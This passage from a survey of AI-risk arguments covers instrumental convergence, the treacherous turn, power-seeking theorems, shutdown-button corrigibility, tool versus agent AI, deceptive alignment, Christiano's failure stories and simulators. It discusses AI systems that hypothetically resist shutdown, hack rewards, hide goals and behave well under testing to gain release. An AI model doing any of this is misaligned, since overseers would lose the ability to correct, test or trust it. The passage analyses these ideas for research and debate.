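5. Human dependence: people consist of useful material and rely on resources that the machine could use for something else.
6. Therefore the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

This conclusion is about what could happen, whereas Bostrom asks in his chapter whether doom is the default outcome. Gallow notes that Bostrom hedged, writing only of "the outlines of an argument", while Yudkowsky said in 2023 that the obvious result of building such a machine under current conditions was that everyone would die.

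Bostrom defends orthogonality by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have all of that skill and have calculating digits of pi as its only goal. Even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, the machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them. The thesis refutes the assumption that an intelligent machine must be kind, but it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds that it does not establish how easy any of them would be to build, and it cannot be used to predict what values a particular kind of training will produce. It is therefore compatible with the objection in Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing, and so do not acquire one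 without the other.

Instrumental convergence is meant to show why even a modest goal could be dangerous. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count, since each check makes success very slightly more certain. He says this depends on the machine giving up nothing it cares about for the extra resources. He also allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine with rivals of similar power. On this argument, the danger is therefore greatest when the machine already has a decisive advantage.

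The case for a decisive advantage relies on an old idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Burden and colleagues quote. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast capability grows. If two projects are six months apart, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival when capability doubles every year, and 67 million times as capable when it doubles every week. The other premises do not establish which rate is more realistic.

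The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later wrote a version of the argument that does not assume a single winner, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith argues that companies will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, that misaligned agents will be much easier to build than aligned ones but still attractive to deploy, and that some misaligned agents will seek power until humanity has none left.

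Bostrom argued that developers could not rely on testing a machine before releasing it, because a machine with hostile goals would have a reason to behave well during tests in order to be released. He called this problem the treacherous turn. Danaher worried that if Bostrom is right, no amount of good behaviour could count as evidence of safety.

Passing tests is evidence that a machine is not hostile if hostile machines sometimes slip up. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a machine is hostile before testing. If a hostile machine would pass every test, then 500 passes leave the chance at 1 in 10. If it would have a 1 in 100 chance of giving itself away in each test, the same 500 passes cut the chance to less than 1 in 1,000. The treacherous turn is therefore most worrying if machines become skilled at deception before anyone has caught a less skilled one trying to deceive people.

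### The power-seeking theorems

Shah also co-authored *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attempt to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. The paper studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each.

A toy case gives the idea. An agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among N others. We know nothing about its goals, so we treat the values of all N + 1 outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Every outcome then has the same chance of being the best one. That chance is 1/(N + 1) for shutdown, so

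P(the best outcome requires staying on) = N/(N + 1)

If an agent can reach three outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down, and its goal is equally likely to favor any of the four, the probability that its goal favors staying on is 75%. If staying on makes 99 outcomes available, the probability rises to 99%. This holds even if the agent places no value on its own survival.

Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that does not assume random draws. For any set of values, they considered every way of assigning those values to the outcomes. Suppose the values are 3, 1 and 0, and the outcomes are shutdown, A and B. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, and A or B gets it in the other four, so in this sense most goals favour staying on.

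They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across many possible goals. If each state's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3. Their theorems also apply to games such as Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possible futures. For agents that maximise average reward over the long run, most reward functions favour escaping the ghost, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's usual score.

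The theorems cover agents that act perfectly in finite environments they can fully observe. Turner and his co-authors only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Turner extended the theory to learned behaviour in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But he has also argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this caution applies to his own theorems.

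Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. In the toy case with three outcomes for staying on, 100 dream states would cut the probability of staying on from 75% to 3/103, or about 3%. This would probably not work as a safety measure, since an agent is unlikely to care much which sheep it counts. But if we can't predict much about the agent's behavior from the number of dream states, we may not be able to predict much from the number of states outside Dreamland either. We need to know which differences between outcomes matter to the agent.

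He also points out that avoiding shutdown is far from overthrowing humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that the machine would want power strongly enough to disempower everyone else, and would have no strong objection to doing so.

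### Whether goals are random draws

Gallow examines how much follows if a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He first separates two claims that Bostrom treated as one: that resources would help an agent get what it wants, and that the agent will therefore seek them. Having a billion dollars would help Gallow get what he wants, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much effort and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would not hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

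He then shows that in a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose that in the toy case, events beyond the agent's control decide which of the N outcomes it gets if it stays on. Under Gallow's assumptions, the probability that it prefers to stay on then falls from N/(N + 1) to one half, however large N is. The agent is more likely than not to prefer staying on only when it will be able to choose among the outcomes later.

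Gallow finds three biases in the choices of an agent with random desires. A bias here means only that an act has a better than 1 in n chance of being chosen from n options, so with ten options an 11% chance would count. The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average and is seldom the highest among the options. The second is towards keeping one's present desires. The third is towards acts that allow more choices later, which is why the agent in the original toy case tends to stay on. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources.

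Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He uses a random goal to express our ignorance of what an agent wants, and proves that power is a convergent goal in a limited sense. But he also proves that many choices cannot be ranked by power until we know the agent's goal. Ranking choices by power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, so his defence is strongest where one could gain a decisive advantage.

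In practice nobody draws an AI system's goals at random. Gallow thinks it fair to suspect that a machine trained for a task will want to do that task, but sets the matter aside for the sake of argument. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

This could make resistance to shutdown less or more likely than N/(N + 1) suggests. A system trained to finish one job and stop may rank shutdown first. A system trained to raise a company's profits over ten years may need to stay on for nearly every outcome it ranks highly. The formula assumes that nothing is known about the system's goal, so it is no basis for estimating how often real systems will resist.

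### The research agenda at MIRI

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would probably find a way around any limit on its abilities, so people have to get its values right. This argument supports research into how to do so, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the mathematics. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of such AI and took its present name in 2012.

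One of its problems was corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues examined an agent with a shutdown button. Burden and colleagues summarise the difficulty. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a purchasing agent expects a utility of 80 from its ordinary work.

- If shutdown is worth 20, the agent will try to stop anyone from pressing the button.
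- If shutdown is worth 95, it will misbehave until someone presses it.
- If shutdown is worth exactly 80, the agent can gamble. A reckless deal that pays 150 or 0 with equal chances is worth only 75, less than ordinary work. But if the agent can force a shutdown whenever the deal fails, the deal is worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 80 = 115.

Soares and his colleagues assumed that the system maximises a utility function that its designers can write down and adjust. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since worked on the same problem and expects the solution to include conditions on an agent's preferences.

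MIRI's work on decision theory concerned how a machine should choose when others can copy it or predict what it will do. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Under standard causal decision theory, each copy treats the other's choice as already fixed. Defecting then scores higher whatever the other does, so both defect and score 1. If the copies instead recognise that they are running the same calculation, both cooperate and score 3. Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory from this idea. The theory matters most if future systems choose by an explicit rule that other systems can read.

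Researchers studying self-modifying agents took up Omohundro's drive to self-improvement. A machine that designs a cleverer successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to this trust. A consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that requires a proof that its successor's reasoning is sound can therefore approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, and their successors must be weaker again. This is a serious problem for machines that rewrite themselves by formal proof, but companies replace one trained network with another without requiring such a proof.

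By 2018 MIRI's researchers had grouped much of this work under "embedded agency", which also covers AIXI's anvil problem. They added the problem of stopping parts of a machine from pursuing their own goals. Of all the problems on the agenda, this one depended least on how people would build advanced AI, and it applies directly to a network whose training produces a goal that nobody chose.

The agenda left out job loss, discrimination and misuse, and solving all of its problems would not have prevented them. A corrigible purchasing system would still put the clerks out of work. It might also make fraud easier, since it would accept correction from a thief who had stolen the manager's password. Bostrom's book did discuss falling wages, in a chapter about a world with many AI systems. But if one machine is likely to gain a decisive advantage soon after it is built, lower wages are a minor concern,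 and a small institute has good reason to work on that machine's goals.

That reasoning depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. While MIRI was studying agents with explicit utility functions, the rest of the field was turning to neural networks, which had no such function for a designer to write or adjust.

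## 2011 to 2022: Tools, services and trained networks as alternative models

MIRI's agenda assumed that advanced AI would be an agent with a utility function. In 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, this assumption counted against it with GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, replied in a long public post that GiveWell did not plan to recommend it to donors. One of his three main objections was that the institute had neglected tool AI.

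### Google Maps as a picture of advanced AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The scoring does not depend on whether the driver follows the route, so nothing in it favours tricking the driver.

He thought that a system far more intelligent than any human could work in the same way. He had sketched such a program a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. The pseudocode in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) amounts to four steps:

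1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the predicted outcomes and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user, along with its likely consequences.

A program is an agent if its last step is to carry out an action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky believed programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, so he wanted people to picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

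In the earlier steel example, a tool would display a score of 64 for the cheaper supplier and 60 for the reliable one, and show that 30% of the cheaper supplier's deliveries are late. A manager who knows that a late delivery would stop the factory can see that the program gives lateness too little weight. The manager can correct this, which lowers the cheaper supplier's score to 55, before anything is ordered, whereas an agent with the same mistake would already have bought the steel.

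Karnofsky told Tallinn that such a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, including control of the world. On this view, the expected failure was misuse. The remedy was to put checks on the tool's owners, since research on giving machines good values would do little to restrain a greedy one.

Tallinn replied that a tool would be easy to convert into an agent, because someone could write a short "master program" that repeatedly asks the tool what to do next and does it. He also expected competing groups to cut the time their tools spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist, but he thought the first reckless group with a powerful tool would probably win before a race could develop. In 2012 he added that a programmer in a hurry to gain power would also ignore theories of safe goals. He concluded that the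 sensible precaution was security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the argument over AIXI

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012 that "just make suggestions" sounded safe only because it was in English, and that problems would appear once someone tried to write it as mathematics.

Reporting a plan is itself a hard problem. The full explanation for one of Deep Blue's pawn moves is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers might then require plans that people can understand, but the program would have to choose among explanations and would need a way to score them.

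Suppose a program scores explanations by how accurate they turn out to be. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the prediction comes true at no cost. Scoring explanations by their results has the opposite flaw, because a useful falsehood can score higher than the truth. In both cases the program selects its words for their effect on the reader, and so acts on the world through that person.

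The dispute about deception depends mainly on whether a program's reports are selected for their effect on people. Karnofsky was right that a program has no incentive to mislead if they are not, which is nearly the case for Google Maps. The incentive returns when designers score the reports by how readers respond, as AI companies later did by training language models partly on people's ratings of their answers.

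Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He thought it unfair to call the institute negligent for not discussing tool AI, because it had not seemed the obvious answer to pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, conceded that it had not answered the tool argument clearly in writing.

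Both men also used AIXI in their arguments. Because AIXI is exactly defined, Karnofsky could ask what a version that only reported its best action would look like, though he did not consider AIXI a promising design.

Yudkowsky objected that people would be unable to understand the most important parts of the tool's report. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may model atoms, people or something humans have no word for. Its formula can rank actions by reward, but it doesn't describe how those actions would affect people. A tool version might print a long message for its user to send, with an expected reward of 940 out of 1,000. The user could not tell whether the reward would come from curing a disease or from seizing the reward button, and sending the message might cause the seizure. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 post, wrote that a tool designed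 by Hutter would kill him just as AIXI would.

Karnofsky replied that software developers routinely overcome this difficulty. Nobody could make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route on the screen makes its predictions clear. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film.

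AIXI shows that separating calculation from action does not make a plan readable. But it is an extreme case because its designer specifies nothing about how it represents the world, whereas the developers of Google Maps chose to represent roads and junctions. Neural networks are closer to AIXI in this respect, since training, not a programmer, determines what their internal numbers represent.

### Why companies turn tools into agents

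The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a safe and readable tool would lose out to agents in the market. The economic part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose software takes 10 minutes to prepare an order and a manager takes 10 minutes to approve it. Making the software 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 10.1, so orders go out only about twice as fast. Removing the manager as well cuts the total to six seconds. The manager's approval therefore accounts for more of the total time as the software gets faster.

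People who work with a program may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the opposing team's human player, including mouse slips.

Gwern thought agents would be more intelligent too. A system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run next often learns more from the same effort. An agent can also decline to act and do only what a tool would do, so with enough experience it should never do worse. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because the tool is one of its owner's most capable resources.

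The argument about intelligence is weaker than the economic one. Later language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any experiments. A company that fears a rare but ruinous mistake may also want a slower system with a person in charge, and Gwern accepts that regulation and such fears could delay agents. But the commercial forecast has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are trying to turn their systems into agents because customers want agents. The commercial disadvantage of tools does not refute Karnofsky's claim that they are safer, but it means that somebody would have to pay for the extra safety or require it by law.

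### Karnofsky's other objections

Even a convincing defence of the agent model would not have won GiveWell's recommendation, because Karnofsky also objected to the institute's plan on its own terms. He imagined that the institute had designed a machine with a supposedly safe utility function, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory before the world's fate depended on it. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. For comparison, he quoted the writer Wei Dai on cryptography, where experts have proved a scheme secure and later found the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong.

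His third main objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many things happening in a particular way. He argued that specialised tools might change the world so much before general AI arrived that earlier theories became useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and he saw little evidence for its apparent belief that its staff were unusually rational. It published little and had not tested its abilities by, for instance, producing a commercially useful invention. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected that reasoning and noted that the institute's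 most prominent people also rejected it.

Yet he considered reducing the risk of extinction a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it could save their money for other organisations. Someone who fully accepted the institute's model of AI could have agreed with him that donors should not give the institute more money.

### How Open Philanthropy came to prioritise AI

GiveWell's programme for less conventional giving grew into Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. By 2016 Karnofsky was making AI risk one of its major priorities, and published an unusually detailed account of why he had changed his mind.

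According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky's most important change of mind was about why experts were silent. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments, and his best guess at their argument was the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and came to think that their colleagues mostly lacked interest in the subject or feared looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal in mind.

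The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 strengthened this impression. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book because its message was so close to what the institute had been saying for years. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents to criticise the book. A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

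Changes in the technology also mattered, though he gave them less weight. Reinforcement learning made it seem that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool, and deep neural networks made it hard to see how a program had reached its answer. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that most superhuman programs were built by people who had worked out the right algorithm, and that programs seldom reached that level by learning from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

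He did not abandon the tool model altogether. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a source of uncertainty, because the loss of control Bostrom described could happen only if an advanced AI worked as an agent, and useful tools might come first. The review mentioned job loss among the concerns that staff had not examined closely.

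For its planning, Open Philanthropy adopted a term that did not depend on any one model of advanced AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under this definition, transformative AI could consist of tools, services or an agent.

In May 2016 Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. His impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions. But he thought the problem was an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist, because the stakes were so high and so few people were working on it. At that stage he mainly committed senior staff time, because few projects were ready to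 fund.

He ranked misuse and accidents first because either could become a global catastrophe. He ranked job loss and inequality lower because they would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, their worst case was less extreme, and other people were already paying more attention to them. He described this ranking as tentative.

Some evidence supported Karnofsky's new explanation of the experts' silence. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25, and most of the people it spoke to had not thought much about the risks. But a few prominent researchers whom it suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made the field look more sympathetic than it was. Karnofsky also listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his move from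 sceptic to advocate was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. The argument about tools and agents was only part of the reason for that move, and his new reading of the experts also contributed.

### AI as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler revived the case against the single agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He called his model comprehensive AI services. A service performs a particular task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and time. Some services develop new services. Together they could eventually do nearly everything people want done, at a superhuman level, without anyone building a general agent with long-term goals of its own.

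Drexler also modeled self-improving AI differently from I. J. Good, who imagined a single machine designing its own successor. In Drexler's model, companies automate the tasks that make up AI research one at a time. Progress could still become very fast, but people would have many opportunities to inspect and redirect it.

The manufacturer from the first section might use one service to forecast demand, another to compare quotes and a third to look for fraud. None of them has all the passwords or works towards a target for months. Suppose two checking services each miss 10% of bad orders. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad orders get past both. If the same company trained both on the same data, they may miss many of the same orders, and the figure could be close to 10%. The safety of a system of services therefore depends heavily on how different its parts are.

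Under this model, Bostrom's single machine with a decisive advantage is a less pressing worry, because a world that already has superhuman security services could defend itself against a rogue agent. Misuse and disruption become more urgent, because criminals and armies could use cheap services as easily as manufacturers could. Services could also replace one occupation after another before anyone built a general agent. Drexler did not claim that agents were impossible or safe. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he wrote that the importance of agent-focused concerns "is assumed, not debated".

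Gwern's economic argument applies here too, because passing work between separate services takes time and a customer may prefer one system that handles everything. Developers also went on to build systems that were less specialised than those Drexler described. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was a single network trained to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. A company can still give such a network short, separate tasks and treat each as a service. The safety that Drexler hoped to get partly from specialisation then has to come from limits on the task and on access.

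### Accidents in trained systems

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy, had joined the 2011 telephone conversation between Karnofsky and Tallinn. He doubted then that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would be useful categories at all. Five years later he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described the dangers in terms of the machine learning systems that researchers were already building. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem:

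- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster than going round.
- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess covers the mess up or shuts off its camera.
- Limited oversight: people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
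- Changed conditions: habits that were safe in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

None of this requires superintelligence. The same failure can break a vase today and cause a disaster when a more capable system controls something important, so engineers can practise on the small version. They can also test remedies. If the quick route past the vase earns 10 points and the slower one earns 8, a penalty of 5 for breaking things makes the robot take the slower route. However, a general penalty for changing the room might stop it from cleaning.

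The paper gave researchers who disliked speculation about extinction a reason to work on some of the same problems as researchers who feared it. It left privacy, fairness, deliberate abuse and the economic effects of AI largely to others. It focused on behaviour that engineers could trace to the objective, the data or the training process, and said little about what might happen if training produced a system with goals of its own.

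### Goals that training produces by accident

Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined that possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for weights that score well on the training objective. Hubinger and his co-authors asked what would happen if the resulting network also searched, comparing possible actions by an objective of its own, and they called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Training selects the network for its behaviour, so its own objective only has to produce good results on the training examples.

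Suppose engineers train a purchasing network to keep costs down, and every practice order is for steel that the factory needs. Larger discounts then always mean lower costs, so the network might learn to pursue discounts. After release, it has to buy 100 tonnes, which would cost $50,000 at the usual $500 a tonne. It finds a supplier who charges $400 a tonne for orders of 200 tonnes, and buys 200 tonnes for $80,000. The network gets a 20% discount but spends an extra $30,000 on steel that the factory doesn't need. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the engineers specified the right objective but the network learned a different one.

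Engineers would soon notice an error like that. Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training in order to keep its own objective. For example, the discount-seeking network might face 10 more training orders and then 1,000 real ones, and value every discount equally. If it takes unwanted discounts during training, it gains 10 discounts, but the engineers' algorithm changes its objective. If it waits, it gains none from the first 10 orders and up to 1,000 afterwards.

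This calculation gives the network a reason to wait only if three conditions hold. Its objective must extend beyond the current order, it must represent the fact that training could change that objective, and it must predict that the threat of such changes will end. The paper did not show that any existing network met the conditions, or estimate how often training would produce one that did.

It did, however, offer an account of how a machine could acquire a hostile goal that nobody had programmed, which Bostrom's treacherous turn had lacked. If the account is right, writing a better reward is not enough, and passing tests gives limited reassurance. The remedies are to examine a network's internals for signs of search and hidden goals, and to find training methods that are less likely to create them. The analysis does not cover misuse or job loss.

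### Christiano's two stories of failure

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and was then working at OpenAI, described how such failures might spread through society in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Neither of his stories requires one machine to suddenly overtake all the others.

In one story, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure, and goals that are hard to measure fall behind. Christiano contrasted reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. Extra patrols that prevented 100 crimes would cut reports from 500 to 450. If a more awkward reporting form halved the share of crimes that victims report, it would cut reports to 250 without preventing any crimes, so a system rewarded for fewer reports would choose the form over the patrols.

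People can correct a mistake like this if they notice it. In Christiano's story, companies and governments hand over so many decisions to AI systems that the same problem affects profits, news and the information voters use to judge results. Each correction adds another measurable target. Life may appear to improve for years while people gradually lose the ability to steer society. This undermines Karnofsky's first reason for ranking economic harm low, because gradual change leaves time to respond only if people can still tell what is going wrong.

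His other story concerns systems that seek influence. Training might produce some of them by accident, for the reasons Hubinger and colleagues gave, and they would behave well as long as this kept them in use. A war, cyberattack or other shock could then cause a few automated systems to fail. Others would then have more to gain by breaking the rules than by following them, and the failures would spread until people could not regain control.

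To address poor measurement, Christiano proposed research into better ways for people to supervise work they cannot easily judge, including with the help of AI. Addressing influence-seeking requires looking for situations in which a system would misbehave, and avoiding dependence on many systems that could fail together. He presented the stories as the kinds of failure he thought most likely, and they contain no measurements of how quickly people would lose control. The crime example is convincing on a small scale because institutions already manipulate their own statistics. Extending it to a permanent loss of control also requires assuming that courts, journalists and rival organisations would fail to expose the manipulation.

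### Language models as simulators

By 2022 the most capable general systems were language models, which fitted none of the older models of AI well. *Simulators* (2022), written under the name Janus, proposed that a network trained only to predict text is more like a set of physical laws than an agent. The laws determine how any situation develops but do not aim at a particular result. Similarly, the network can continue a text by a saint, a fraudster or a chess commentator, and the characters it produces may have goals even though the network has none of its own.

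Given the start of an email from an honest purchasing manager, the network predicts an honest email, but with the same weights it predicts a request for a bribe if the manager is one who takes bribes. Asking whether the network is honest therefore makes sense only if one specifies the text it has received.

The account explains how agents can emerge from training that never rewards an action. Gwern had considered the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. On this account, the expected failure is that a user or a chance piece of text prompts the network to produce a harmful character when someone has connected the network to email and a bank account. That character can order the wrong steel whether or not the underlying network has goals of its own. The remedies are to control which characters the network produces and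 to study how later training changes them.

*Simulators* gives less weight to the possibility that the network itself has a hidden, permanent goal. That is reasonable for a network that has only learned to predict text, because its training did not reward it for changing the world. It is less reassuring for commercial systems, which developers usually train further with reinforcement learning. This training may only make the network favour one helpful character, or it may create goals of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, and we cannot tell which from the theory alone.

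### The models side by side

| Model | Predicted failure | Favoured remedy | Harms it ranks low or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Karnofsky) | An owner uses the tool to gain power | Readable reports, testing, checks on owners | Takeover by the machine itself |
| AI services (Drexler) | Misuse and rapid disruption | Limited tasks, varied checkers, stronger security | Takeover by a single agent |
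| Accident-prone trained systems (Amodei and colleagues) | Side effects, reward hacking, errors in new conditions | Better rewards, oversight and testing | Deliberate misuse, unfairness, job loss |
| Learned inner goals (Hubinger and colleagues) | A network pursues a goal nobody chose and may hide it | Examining internals, safer kinds of training | Misuse, job loss |
| Measurable targets (Christiano) | People slowly lose the ability to steer society | Better supervision of work that is hard to judge | Sudden takeover by one machine |
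| Influence-seeking systems (Christiano) | Many automated systems fail together after a shock | Searching for hidden misbehaviour, less dependence on AI | Discrimination, everyday fraud |
| Simulators (Janus) | The network produces a harmful character that can act | Control over characters and later training | A permanent goal in the predictive network |

Several of these models leave out job loss for reasons unrelated to its importance. Hubinger and colleagues were analysing what training does to a network, and their conclusions don't depend on how AI affects employment. Karnofsky, by contrast, had a budget to allocate, and he argued in his May 2016 essay that economic harm should be a lower priority. A funder who relied only on the technical papers could easily mistake the omission for a similar judgement.

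## 2003 to 2026: How effective altruists ranked extinction risk against present suffering

When Karnofsky ranked AI accidents above job loss in 2016, he asked how much was at stake and how many people were already working on each problem, two considerations effective altruists use to choose between causes. Bostrom published the best-known argument about the stakes in 2003, before their movement began, and it has very little to do with AI.

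### Bostrom on delay and extinction

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed about 10^13 stars, each supporting 10^10 people, for a total of 10^23 at a time. If each person lives for about a century, each second of delay means the loss of more than ten trillion (10^13) potential lives. For a civilisation that runs simulated minds on computers built around the stars, he put the loss at about 10^29 lives per second.

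These figures seem to support developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew a different conclusion. If settlement comes ten years late, humanity loses ten years of it. If humanity dies out first, it loses all of it, and galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

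of that future. Bostrom likewise says that a cut of one percentage point in existential risk would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By the same sum, a safety measure that holds technology back for ten years pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million. He concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

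The number of stars does not affect this comparison, because delay and extinction mean the loss of the same number of people per year. It does greatly affect a comparison between extinction and malaria.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Bostrom's argument does not tell a donor how much an extra dollar would achieve. Karnofsky devised a method for estimating this around 2013, and in late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it exact definitions. It multiplies three ratios:

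- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness is high where little money is spent, since an extra $1 million doubles the funding of a $1 million field but adds only 0.1% to that of a $1 billion one.

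The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted the method. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* names the criteria scale, solvability and neglectedness, and adds a person's fit for the work. To estimate solvability, staff asked how much of a problem would be solved if the resources devoted to it doubled. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, the answer might be 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow.

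The table compares the risk of extinction from AI with a childhood disease. All the inputs are invented, and only people alive now count.

| | AI extinction risk | Childhood disease |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 80 million (1% of 8 billion) | 10 million |
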